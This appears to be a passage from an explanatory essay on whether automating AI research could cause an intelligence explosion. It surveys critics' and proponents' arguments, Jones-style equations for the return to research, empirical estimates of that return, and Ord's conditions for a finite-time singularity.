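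Speed and copying strengthen the argument because they don't depend on the proportionality thesis. As Chalmers points out, a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

### Do the returns run out?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it would remain if machines replaced the researchers.

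That is probably true, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. By his own figure, the research effort needed for chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it increased about three million times over the same period. If computers had been doing the research, three million times the computing power would have needed to provide only 18 times as much research to maintain the pace of progress, and anything more would have increased it. This calculation leaves out factories and experiments, but it shows that ideas can become much harder to find while the supply of researchers grows even faster.

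Thorstad also disputes that more computing power greatly increases ability. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If research ability also grows only with the logarithm of computing power, the result is Yudkowsky's fizzle. This is Thorstad's most damaging objection, because it could rule out any lasting acceleration.

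How much this damages the argument depends on the measure used. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A player whose rating rises by 400 points every decade improves linearly on this scale, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow about tenfold each decade. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that does rise exponentially. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete, which has grown exponentially in recent years. None of these scales directly measures the ability to design a better AI system.

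Better algorithms can also raise performance without more computing. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, with the later chess program Deep Rybka 3. By his figures, Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher and used about a fifth of the computing power. The example shows that there was room for better software, but because people found those improvements, it doesn't show that a machine could have found them.

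Chollet argued that science is the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI system, and that it progresses roughly linearly. In his view, physics did not advance more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history. In 2013 he noted that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. He blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single machine. But he doesn't establish that bureaucracy is the cause, and ideas becoming harder to find would explain the same facts.

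Chollet claimed that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential growth in practice. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky says that a graph of world output refutes this. World output did grow exponentially, but the population was also growing, so the graph doesn't show that a feedback loop can keep accelerating when its outside inputs are fixed.

### Bottlenecks and surroundings

Two of Thorstad's objections concern limits, and both are sound, but they don't rule out a large acceleration. First, if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the whole can run at most ten times faster. Second, hardware faces physical and financial limits, since the best transistors are only about ten atoms across and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Yet research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year. Yudkowsky's standard reply is that a supernova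 isn't infinitely hot either, but it is still extremely hot. Human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits of intelligence, so machines could go far beyond them before those limits matter.

Chollet's main objection is that intelligence can't be separated from a body, an environment and a culture. He argues that improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more output. His examples include children who grow up without human contact and never develop normal human abilities. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. If he is right that brains were never a serious bottleneck in AI research, better machine brains would hardly accelerate it.

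The theorem gives him little support, because most of the possible problems it covers have no pattern to find. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row, after which a sensible person expects another head. That expectation would be useless if every sequence were equally likely, but the real world contains biased coins and many other regularities. A method that learns a wider range of these patterns is more general in every way that matters in practice.

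Chollet also observed that people with very high IQs don't take over the world or solve every outstanding problem. But human brains are all built to nearly the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so his life is weak evidence about a machine with those advantages. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human players of Go after three days of playing against itself. The comparison is less helpful for AI research, because a Go program can play millions of games inside a computer and get each result immediately, while testing a new way of training models takes time and chips.

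Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary computers for their experiments, progress might speed up by only a factor of 50, because waiting for results would use up most of the advantage. He and Chollet then disagree mainly about how much of the advantage would remain.

In a later post, Chollet described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, because further rounding matters less and less once the ball is nearly round. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes the post and disagrees with most of it. Even if Chollet is right, the limit applies to how well a system uses its experience, so a system near that limit could still run faster or in more copies.

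### What remains to be measured

Thorstad's remaining objection is that claims of sustained, extremely fast growth are extraordinary, so their supporters must provide extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary such a claim looks depends partly on what the growth is compared with. Yudkowsky notes that people have likened an intelligence explosion to the invention of farming, the origin of life and the panic about the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. He suggests modelling the causes of growth instead of picking a favourite precedent.

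The two sides are also partly discussing different speeds. Thorstad says that intelligence doubling every two years is often too slow to count as an explosion, though it would mean a thousandfold increase in twenty years. That rate would easily meet Chalmers's standard, since his "soon after" allows decades. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version, which has the same title. "Undersupported" fits his evidence better, because his objections show that the support for the proportionality thesis and for falling recalcitrance is weak, but they don't show that the returns must be too low.

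AI researchers remain divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies, who see more of the unpublished work but whose employers benefit from high expectations. The interviewers invited 182 people and chose some because they had published on the subject, so the numbers don't represent the whole field.

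The argument for an explosion is that progress will outpace the old trend if each improvement to AI makes the next one sufficiently larger, cheaper or quicker. The points about chimpanzees, Turing and Moore's law are relevant to whether that happens, but none of them establishes how much additional AI research a better AI system can do, or how much further improvement that research produces.

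## How strong must the feedback be for AI progress to speed itself up?

Economists had a way to model research that gets harder as it succeeds long before they applied it to AI. In 1995, Charles Jones wanted to explain why the number of researchers kept growing while economic growth stayed roughly constant. Several recent models of AI progress start from his equation. With A standing for algorithmic efficiency, it reads:

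dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast efficiency improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But researchers working at the same time repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so λ is usually below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

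The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

At β = 0.5, if the team stays the same size, the growth rate of A halves every time A quadruples. Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues checked this against the record of several industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, and found that steady progress had needed ever more research effort. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of research effort still came with about five doublings of the number of transistors.

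### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI can do everything that AI researchers do. If an AI system needs half as much computation as before, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. Research labour then equals the amount of computing hardware, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

According to Ord, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the same move in 1985, in equations for AI that speeds up Moore's law. If the hardware stays fixed, C^λ is constant, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as A grows if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, so progress speeds itself up when r is above 1.

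If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers at work, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. Ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.71. Together these effects raise the growth rate by about 7 percent, so each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.6 months and the third 5.2. The infinite series adds up to about 90 months, so the model reaches its finite-time singularity in about seven and a half years.

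With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8. Doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the growth rate by only 1.32, which is too little to offset the factor of 0.71, so each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before.

The table shows the factor by which efficiency has grown in each case, including the case exactly on the threshold, assuming the first doubling takes six months in all of them.

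| λ | β | r | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 170 | 65,000 | 1.1 trillion |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 64 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 36 | 220 | 1,000 |

Progress can therefore accelerate without being sudden. During the first year, nobody could tell these three cases apart with today's measurements. The accelerating case pulls far ahead only in later years, and by then it may have run into limits that the equation leaves out. A small difference in λ also determines whether progress reaches a singularity or gradually slows, although both cases begin at the same pace.

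The equation describes a growing number of researchers of the same quality, since A counts how many copies the chips can run. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and notes that it doesn't really model rising intelligence. He sees it as a kind of lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that helped more.

### Measuring the return to research

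We can estimate r before research is fully automated by using the same kind of data from human researchers. In Jones's equation, efficiency can grow at a steady percentage rate only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Then λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. Equivalently, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

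Eth and Davidson (2025) collected estimates of this number in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to assess whether better software could cause an intelligence explosion without more hardware. Open Philanthropy funded their work. Most of the estimates come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods by researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

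| Field | Estimate of r | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Computation needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Data needed for training |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | Efficiency of the algorithms |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of the algorithms |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Efficiency of the algorithms |
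| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Efficiency on very large problems |
| AI chips, 2006 to 2022 | about 5 | Computing power per dollar |

Eth and Davidson rely most on evidence from image recognition. From 2012 to 2022, the computation needed to train a program to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. The 90 percent range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best estimate doesn't rule out a value below 1. Preliminary work by Epoch suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

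The other software estimates are less relevant. The logic solvers, linear programming and the chess programs that Epoch studied don't use deep learning. The figure for algorithms in general is particularly rough, since it is the median rate of improvement, 28 percent a year, divided by about 7 percent annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

The image-recognition estimate concerns the computation needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on the computation needed to run one. Eth and Davidson argue that the two have fallen at similar rates. In an OpenAI study, the computation needed to train image-recognition systems halved every 16 months, and the computation needed to run them halved every 15. This supports their argument for image recognition, but a single comparison is weak evidence about the systems that would automate research.

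Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. They think that counting gains from fine-tuning and better harnesses, as well as from more efficient training, could double r. Counting new abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, could double it again. Their best guess is then between 1 and 4. But researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing rapidly, and much of it may have depended on experiments that they couldn't have run otherwise. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed.

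That range leaves the question open, with 1 in the middle on a logarithmic scale. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming hardware stops growing once AI can do all AI research and people don't deliberately slow progress.

Progress could still be fast if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson imagine that the first doubling takes one month, because so many AI researchers are suddenly available. At r = 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, and the whole series of doublings would end within three months. These examples set λ at 1, which means they ignore duplicated effort. A lower λ brings both cases closer to steady exponential growth.

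### What the historical data can't settle

The Epoch researchers who produced most of these estimates also acknowledge their weaknesses. Erdil and colleagues say that dividing one growth rate by another is suitable for rough estimates. The method is exact when research effort and efficiency have both been growing exponentially in step, but it can mislead when λ is small.

It's often unclear whose effort to count. Progress in chess programs could reflect the work of a few people on the leading programs or of everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster, which gives a lower r. For image recognition, a nine-month doubling time and an r of 1.4 imply that the number of researchers doubled roughly every 13 months. If Epoch had counted a narrower group that doubled every eight months, the same progress would give an r of about 0.9, which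 is below the threshold.

Measuring research effort by counting people can also leave out other causes of progress, such as the growing amount of computing power available for experiments. If more experiments caused much of the progress, the standard calculation overstates what additional AI labour could achieve, because it attributes that progress to the researchers. Bloom and colleagues had a similar problem when they studied the falling price of artificial light. Research on generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and they dropped the case because they couldn't assemble a matching record of research effort.

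Efficiency is hard to measure too. An improvement might save much computation on a large model and almost none on a small one, or help with one benchmark but not another. Progress can also come in jumps. The chess program Stockfish improved gradually for years, then improved sharply in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. A smooth curve fitted to such a record can hide that a single idea accounts for much of the gain.

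Most seriously, Erdil and colleagues report that available measures of research effort often explain progress no better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that effort makes no difference. Research effort surely matters, but the data are often too sparse and noisy to show how much. An estimate such as 1.4 therefore depends heavily on the assumption that Jones's equation is right.

### How fast and how large

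Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a simulation with the same kind of equation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The simulation begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the hardware stays fixed and only software improves. Progress depends equally on AI labour and computing power for experiments, so doubling the labour counts as only half a doubling of research input. This halves the value of r that a given λ and β produce.

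To choose r, they begin with Epoch's 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it in five steps:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining.
- They lower it to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing.
- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer collect the easy ideas that become available with each new scale of hardware.
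- They lower it to 1.2, because the easiest improvements will be gone by the time AI can do all the research.

Most of these adjustments are educated guesses, and the result is sensitive to each of them. Without the first adjustment, the final estimate would be about 0.6. To allow for this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58 percent of that range lies above 1, so their probability of roughly 60 percent that progress accelerates after the initial jump follows directly from the range they chose.

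They use 0.6 for λ and say they know of no good evidence for its value. This uncertainty affects the speed more than the threshold, because they take r from historical data rather than calculating it from λ and β. At their median values, each doubling initially takes about 0.97 times as long as the one before, so the acceleration is weaker than in the first worked case, where the ratio was 0.93.

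The simulation also includes a ceiling on how good software can get, and r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches that ceiling. Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point. They estimate this by comparing AI training with human learning and guessing how much better than a human brain a learning system could be. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has covered about a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, counted in doublings. Progress then slows, although software keeps improving for some time.

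They ran the simulation many times with different values and obtained these probabilities:

| AI progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth of progress means a year at the overall pace of recent years, including the gains from more hardware. Three years of progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden consider thirty years of progress in one year unlikely without a major change in how AI works. They thus expect much slower progress than Bostrom, who suggested that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could take days or weeks.

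Much of the result comes from the initial jump in speed. At the median, the new AI researchers make software progress eight times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold speed-up would by itself produce four years' worth of overall progress in a year, even if r were 1 and the pace never rose again. The 60 percent in the table therefore depends partly on a forecast of how useful the first automated researchers will be.

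The evidence for this jump is thin. Five AI researchers who answered a survey expected overall progress to speed up by anywhere from 2 to 20 times. A simple formula with the simulation's median values gives a 15-fold speed-up for software. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32, but they warn that weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by then, leaving less for their successors. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers.

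### Several loops at once

AI could improve other things besides software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for combining feedback loops. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input. The elasticities multiply along a path and add up across separate paths. In the basic model, efficiency affects its own improvement directly, with strength 1 − β, and through AI labour, with strength λ. In the first worked case these strengths are 0.5 and 0.6, and growth accelerates because their sum, 1.1, exceeds 1.

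Feedback loops that are too weak on their own can reach the threshold together. Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, that r is 0.6 in each field, and that spending on computing stays constant. If research effort doubles, software improves by 0.6 doublings and chips by another 0.6. The number of AI researchers depends on both, so it rises by 1.2 doublings, more than the one doubling that started the process. Progress in only one field would raise it by 0.6 doublings, too little to sustain the acceleration.

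Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek extended this reasoning to the whole economy in an April 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. In their model, AI also helps produce ordinary goods and services, and people can invest the extra output in more chips. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly returns diminish in each field of technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector.

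Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Korinek, a co-author, now heads economic research at the Anthropic Institute but did this work at the University of Virginia.

Chips explain much of why the threshold is so low. If AI performs a fraction f of research tasks, and the contributions of different tasks multiply together, doubling the number of AI workers adds only f doublings to research effort. With software and chips together, progress speeds itself up if f × (r for software + r for chips) > 1. With the estimates of 1.4 and 5, f must exceed about 16 percent, even without investing any additional output. In the full model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as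 much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

The threshold depends on the optimistic assumption that the contributions of different tasks multiply, so that enough AI labour on some tasks can make up for slow progress on the rest. In practice, the tasks that only people can do may hold everything else back. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but show that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough.

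The low threshold doesn't imply a fast takeoff either. When the combined feedback loops are only slightly above it, the model can take many decades to reach a singularity. In one illustration, which leaves out the bottlenecks, AI does all software research and a small fraction of the work elsewhere, and the singularity arrives within six years.

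## Could capability really grow without limit in a finite time?

Several of the equations so far reach infinity on a definite date. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that founded AI research, calculated such a date for AI. Ord gives a simplified version of his model, which works like Yudkowsky's example of chips that speed up their own designers. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only four years in total.

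Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, included the cost of the machines. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI. His equations are:

dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

Under the first, the same spending adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. Under the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. The constant 0.173 makes the price of computing halve every four years if the research community stays at its original size.

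Together, the equations make c infinite at a date that depends on spending. If R = 1, meaning that a year's spending would buy a second community at the initial prices, this takes about four and a half years. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending and about 21 and a half with a hundredth, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff didn't believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and that the critical assumption was the continued fall in the price of computing. He forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. But in his equations, the community doubles after about five years, is ten times its original size after about ten, and reaches a hundred times only six weeks before the infinite date,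 so even this limited forecast depends on the equations holding almost until they break down.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares the infinities in growth models to those in theories of gravity, which show where a theory stops applying but leave it useful elsewhere. He also criticises a 2007 economics paper that rejected every growth law leading to infinite knowledge in finite time. The paper assumed that a growth law must hold forever, which is a demanding requirement for a simple model.

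### Between exponential and infinite

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1999) examined how weak the feedback between knowledge and computer speed could be and still produce a singularity, in which speed becomes infinite at a finite date. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. Speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, if people add knowledge at a steady rate, but reaches a singularity if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed. He decided this assumption was too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. With computers still adding the knowledge, speed grows exponentially if it is proportional to knowledge, but the singularity returns if speed rises with the square of knowledge.

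Moravec (2003) examined the range between these cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If ability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A raised to some power, an exponent of 1 gives exponential growth and any larger exponent gives a singularity, though it can be far away. For a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year, an exponent of 2 puts the singularity in year 10, an exponent of 1.1 in year 100, and an exponent of 1.01 in year 1,000. After a century, the curve with exponent 1.01 has reached about 38,000, which is still less than twice the roughly 22,000 reached by the exponential, although only the first curve leads to infinity in a finite time.

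He then tried multiplying A by a logarithm instead of raising it to a power:

dA/dt = A × (1 + log A)

This gives the double exponential growth that Kurzweil claimed for computing. With the same starting pace of 10 percent a year, A is about 600 in year 20 and 190 million in year 30, compared with 20 for the plain exponential in year 30. By then A doubles every four months, but it is still finite on every date. Squaring the logarithm is enough to make A infinite in a finite time again.

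Kurzweil preferred growth proportional to A log A. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes, he supported this by arguing that a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value to n users is n log n. He tentatively ruled out anything faster because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

That is a reason to doubt the infinity, but it doesn't show which part of a faster growth law is wrong. Sandberg also points out that Kurzweil's earlier model stays finite only because spending on computing grows at a fixed rate. If advances in knowledge made spending grow faster, which is close to what Kurzweil says happens, his equations would have a finite-time singularity.

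Ord states the general rule. Let f(A) be the rate at which ability grows when it has reached the level A. A small gain dA takes the time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these times:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

A singularity occurs if this integral is finite, provided that f(A) stays positive as A grows. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Growth proportional to A log A narrowly fails it, because successive doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of these times grows without limit. If growth is instead proportional to A (log A)², the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and that series never adds up to more than 1.65.

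In equations of this kind, only a narrow range of growth laws outpaces every exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, and slightly more duplicated effort or slightly harder research could push growth out of that range. Ord still finds A log A plausible if the two factors have separate causes. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers, and log A could reflect how each becomes a little more productive as the others share their discoveries.

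### Why the length of each step matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, AI developers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute to its successor. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps, and finds that singularities become much harder to produce.

Suppose that ability, A, starts at 1 and that each round of improvement adds A². If ability grows continuously at a rate of A² per six months, it becomes infinite after six months. If each round instead takes six months and delivers its gain at the end, ability has only reached 2 by then. It rises to 6 after one year, 42 after eighteen months and 1,806 after two years. Six months later it is above three million, and after five years it is a 209-digit number.

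These numbers are enormous but finite, because any date lies finitely many rounds after the start and each round adds a finite amount. The same is true if each round adds e^A, which makes ability grow as a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller each round. It's also true if the rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, such as a month or a second. A process with a fixed generation time can't produce a singularity, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

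Even so, the doubling time can fall towards zero. In the example, the first doubling takes six months. In the fourth round, ability rises 43-fold, an average of one doubling every 34 days, and in the fifth it doubles every 17 days on average. Ord warns that doubling times combine how much a round achieves with how long it lasts, and only the length of the rounds determines whether ability can become infinite in a finite time.

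His Singularity Theorem gives the exact requirement. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Ability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many parts.
- Ability grows beyond every limit as the number of rounds increases. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

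If the rounds of improvement take infinite time in total, only finitely many fit before any date, so ability is still finite on that date. If ability has an upper limit, even infinitely many rounds can't take it past that limit. But if the total time is finite and ability has no upper limit, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and ability passes any given level during one of them.

According to Ord, Moravec had noticed the same boundary for the speed of computers. Suppose the first generation takes two years and each generation speeds up the work on the next. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, ten generations take 5.9 years, a thousand take 15, and the total grows without limit as more are added. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years.

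The theorem classifies processes by whether they reach infinity, which can be a poor guide to their practical importance. Ord compares two processes. The first multiplies A by 2^A in each round, and its rounds shorten as 1/n. The second adds only 1/n in each round, and its rounds shorten as 1/n^1.01. Only the second has a singularity. If both start at A = 1 and the first round takes a year, the first process reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years, when the second is at about 3. The second reaches roughly 70 after half a century and becomes infinite about fifty years later.

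Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that the development cycle limits the pace, using a different model in which gains in AI ability feed back into research after a fixed delay. The model's reproduction number is how many further gains of the same size each gain leads to, after allowing for research getting harder. If that number is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of a small extra improvement can at most double every six months. More money, chips or researchers can bring growth closer to this limit but can't raise the limit without shortening the delay. The result applies to small changes around an existing trend, so it doesn't limit how fast total ability can rise.

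### Infinity on which scale?

The shape of a growth curve also depends on how researchers measure ability. The same improvement can look linear on one scale and exponential on another if the first is the logarithm of the second, as with chess ratings and winning odds. Ord sees no agreed way to decide which scale measures "intelligence" itself, or even whether the question has an answer.

Plotting capability on a logarithmic scale can make super-exponential growth look slower, but it can't remove a singularity. Moravec's double exponential becomes an ordinary exponential on this scale. A hyperbola that becomes infinite in year 10 still does so, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

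Other changes of scale do remove the infinity. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a machine gets one task in a hundred wrong, it completes about a hundred tasks per failure, and at one error in a thousand it completes about a thousand. If it stops making errors, this measure becomes infinite, although the share of correct answers has risen only from 99.9 to 100 percent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term borrowed from physics, because a different measure would remove it.

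A widely used measure of AI progress has a similar property. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. A model with a 10 percent chance of ruining its work in each hour's worth of a task would have a horizon of 6.6 hours. At 1 percent per hour the horizon would be 69 hours, and at 0.1 percent it would be 693. If the chance fell to zero, the horizon would be infinite.

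Such a model could do the kinds of task METR tests, however long, without failing. It might still be poor at learning from a few examples or thinking of new ideas, and another model might do the same tasks with far less computing power. Ord also doubts that a longer time horizon would make generation times much shorter, because the horizon measures how long a model can keep working, not how fast it works. Reaching an infinite time horizon would be an impressive engineering achievement, but it wouldn't show that intelligence had become infinite or even that an intelligence explosion had happened.

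As a measure of general ability, computational efficiency has the same weakness. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Ord suggests that even unlimited computing power might leave a model weak in fields where a computer cannot check the answers.

### From rising growth to a plateau

Growth could also stop long before the mathematics requires it. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

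- Intelligence itself may have limits. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't win a game from a hopeless position.
- A given amount of matter and energy may support only so much intelligence, and resources beyond the solar system would take a long time to reach.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer of any kind.
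- The best possible neural network may likewise be far worse than the best possible algorithm.
- The available training data may lack information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people don't put into words.
- The first system in the chain may have flaws that stop progress before any of the other limits matter.

An explosion that stopped at the fourth of these limits could produce machines far more capable than people without coming close to perfect rationality. Two explosions could also end at different levels if they started with different algorithms or data.

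Besides any ceiling on ability, a minimum generation time limits how fast ability can rise. This time varies widely among the loops through which AI could improve itself. Replacing the machines that print the finest circuits on chips takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest loops are not necessarily the likeliest route to a singularity, because a model that keeps rewriting its own software without changing its weights will probably soon run out of useful changes. Ord considers it very unlikely that the important loops could become arbitrarily short.

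He describes a plausible explosion in four phases. At first, people do all the research and ability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can't get any shorter, ability grows exponentially again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

A numerical example shows how the middle phases fit together. Suppose that each generation doubles ability, that the first takes 12 months, and that each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Without a minimum time per generation, ability becomes infinite after ten years. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. This limit makes no difference for the first nine years, by which time ability has doubled 24 times, a 17-million-fold increase. After that, ability doubles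 every month. At the ten-year mark, it is about eight billion times its starting value.

The hyperbolic model would therefore have been exactly right for most of the period and badly wrong in the last few months. Ord considers these phases a plausible scenario, not a forecast. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, ability would grow linearly after generation times stopped falling.

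### Sudden without being infinite

Rejecting the idea that capability could become infinite in a finite time doesn't make a slow takeoff more likely. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve.

A rise in ability can look sudden without any acceleration. Sandberg gives a model, based on a suggestion by Yudkowsky, in which machine ability grows linearly but people notice differences mainly near the human level. If machine ability rose by one point a year from zero, and nearly all people scored between 95 and 100, machines would seem incompetent for 95 years, pass through the human range in five, and keep improving at the same pace.

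In Hanson's 1998 model, summarised by Sandberg, companies start replacing people with machines once the machines become cheap enough. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as before and doubles in months instead of years. This transition could take only a few years if computing prices keep falling at their usual rate. Hanson didn't assume that the faster economy would also speed up technological progress, which would have shortened the transition further.

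Recognising a singularity in advance is much harder. The blow-up condition and the two conditions in the theorem depend on the whole future course of the process, so we can't tell from any finite record whether they hold. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third is accelerating. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, ability would grow about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite. The same three months could also be the start of a hyperbola, or of an S-curve that levels off the following year.

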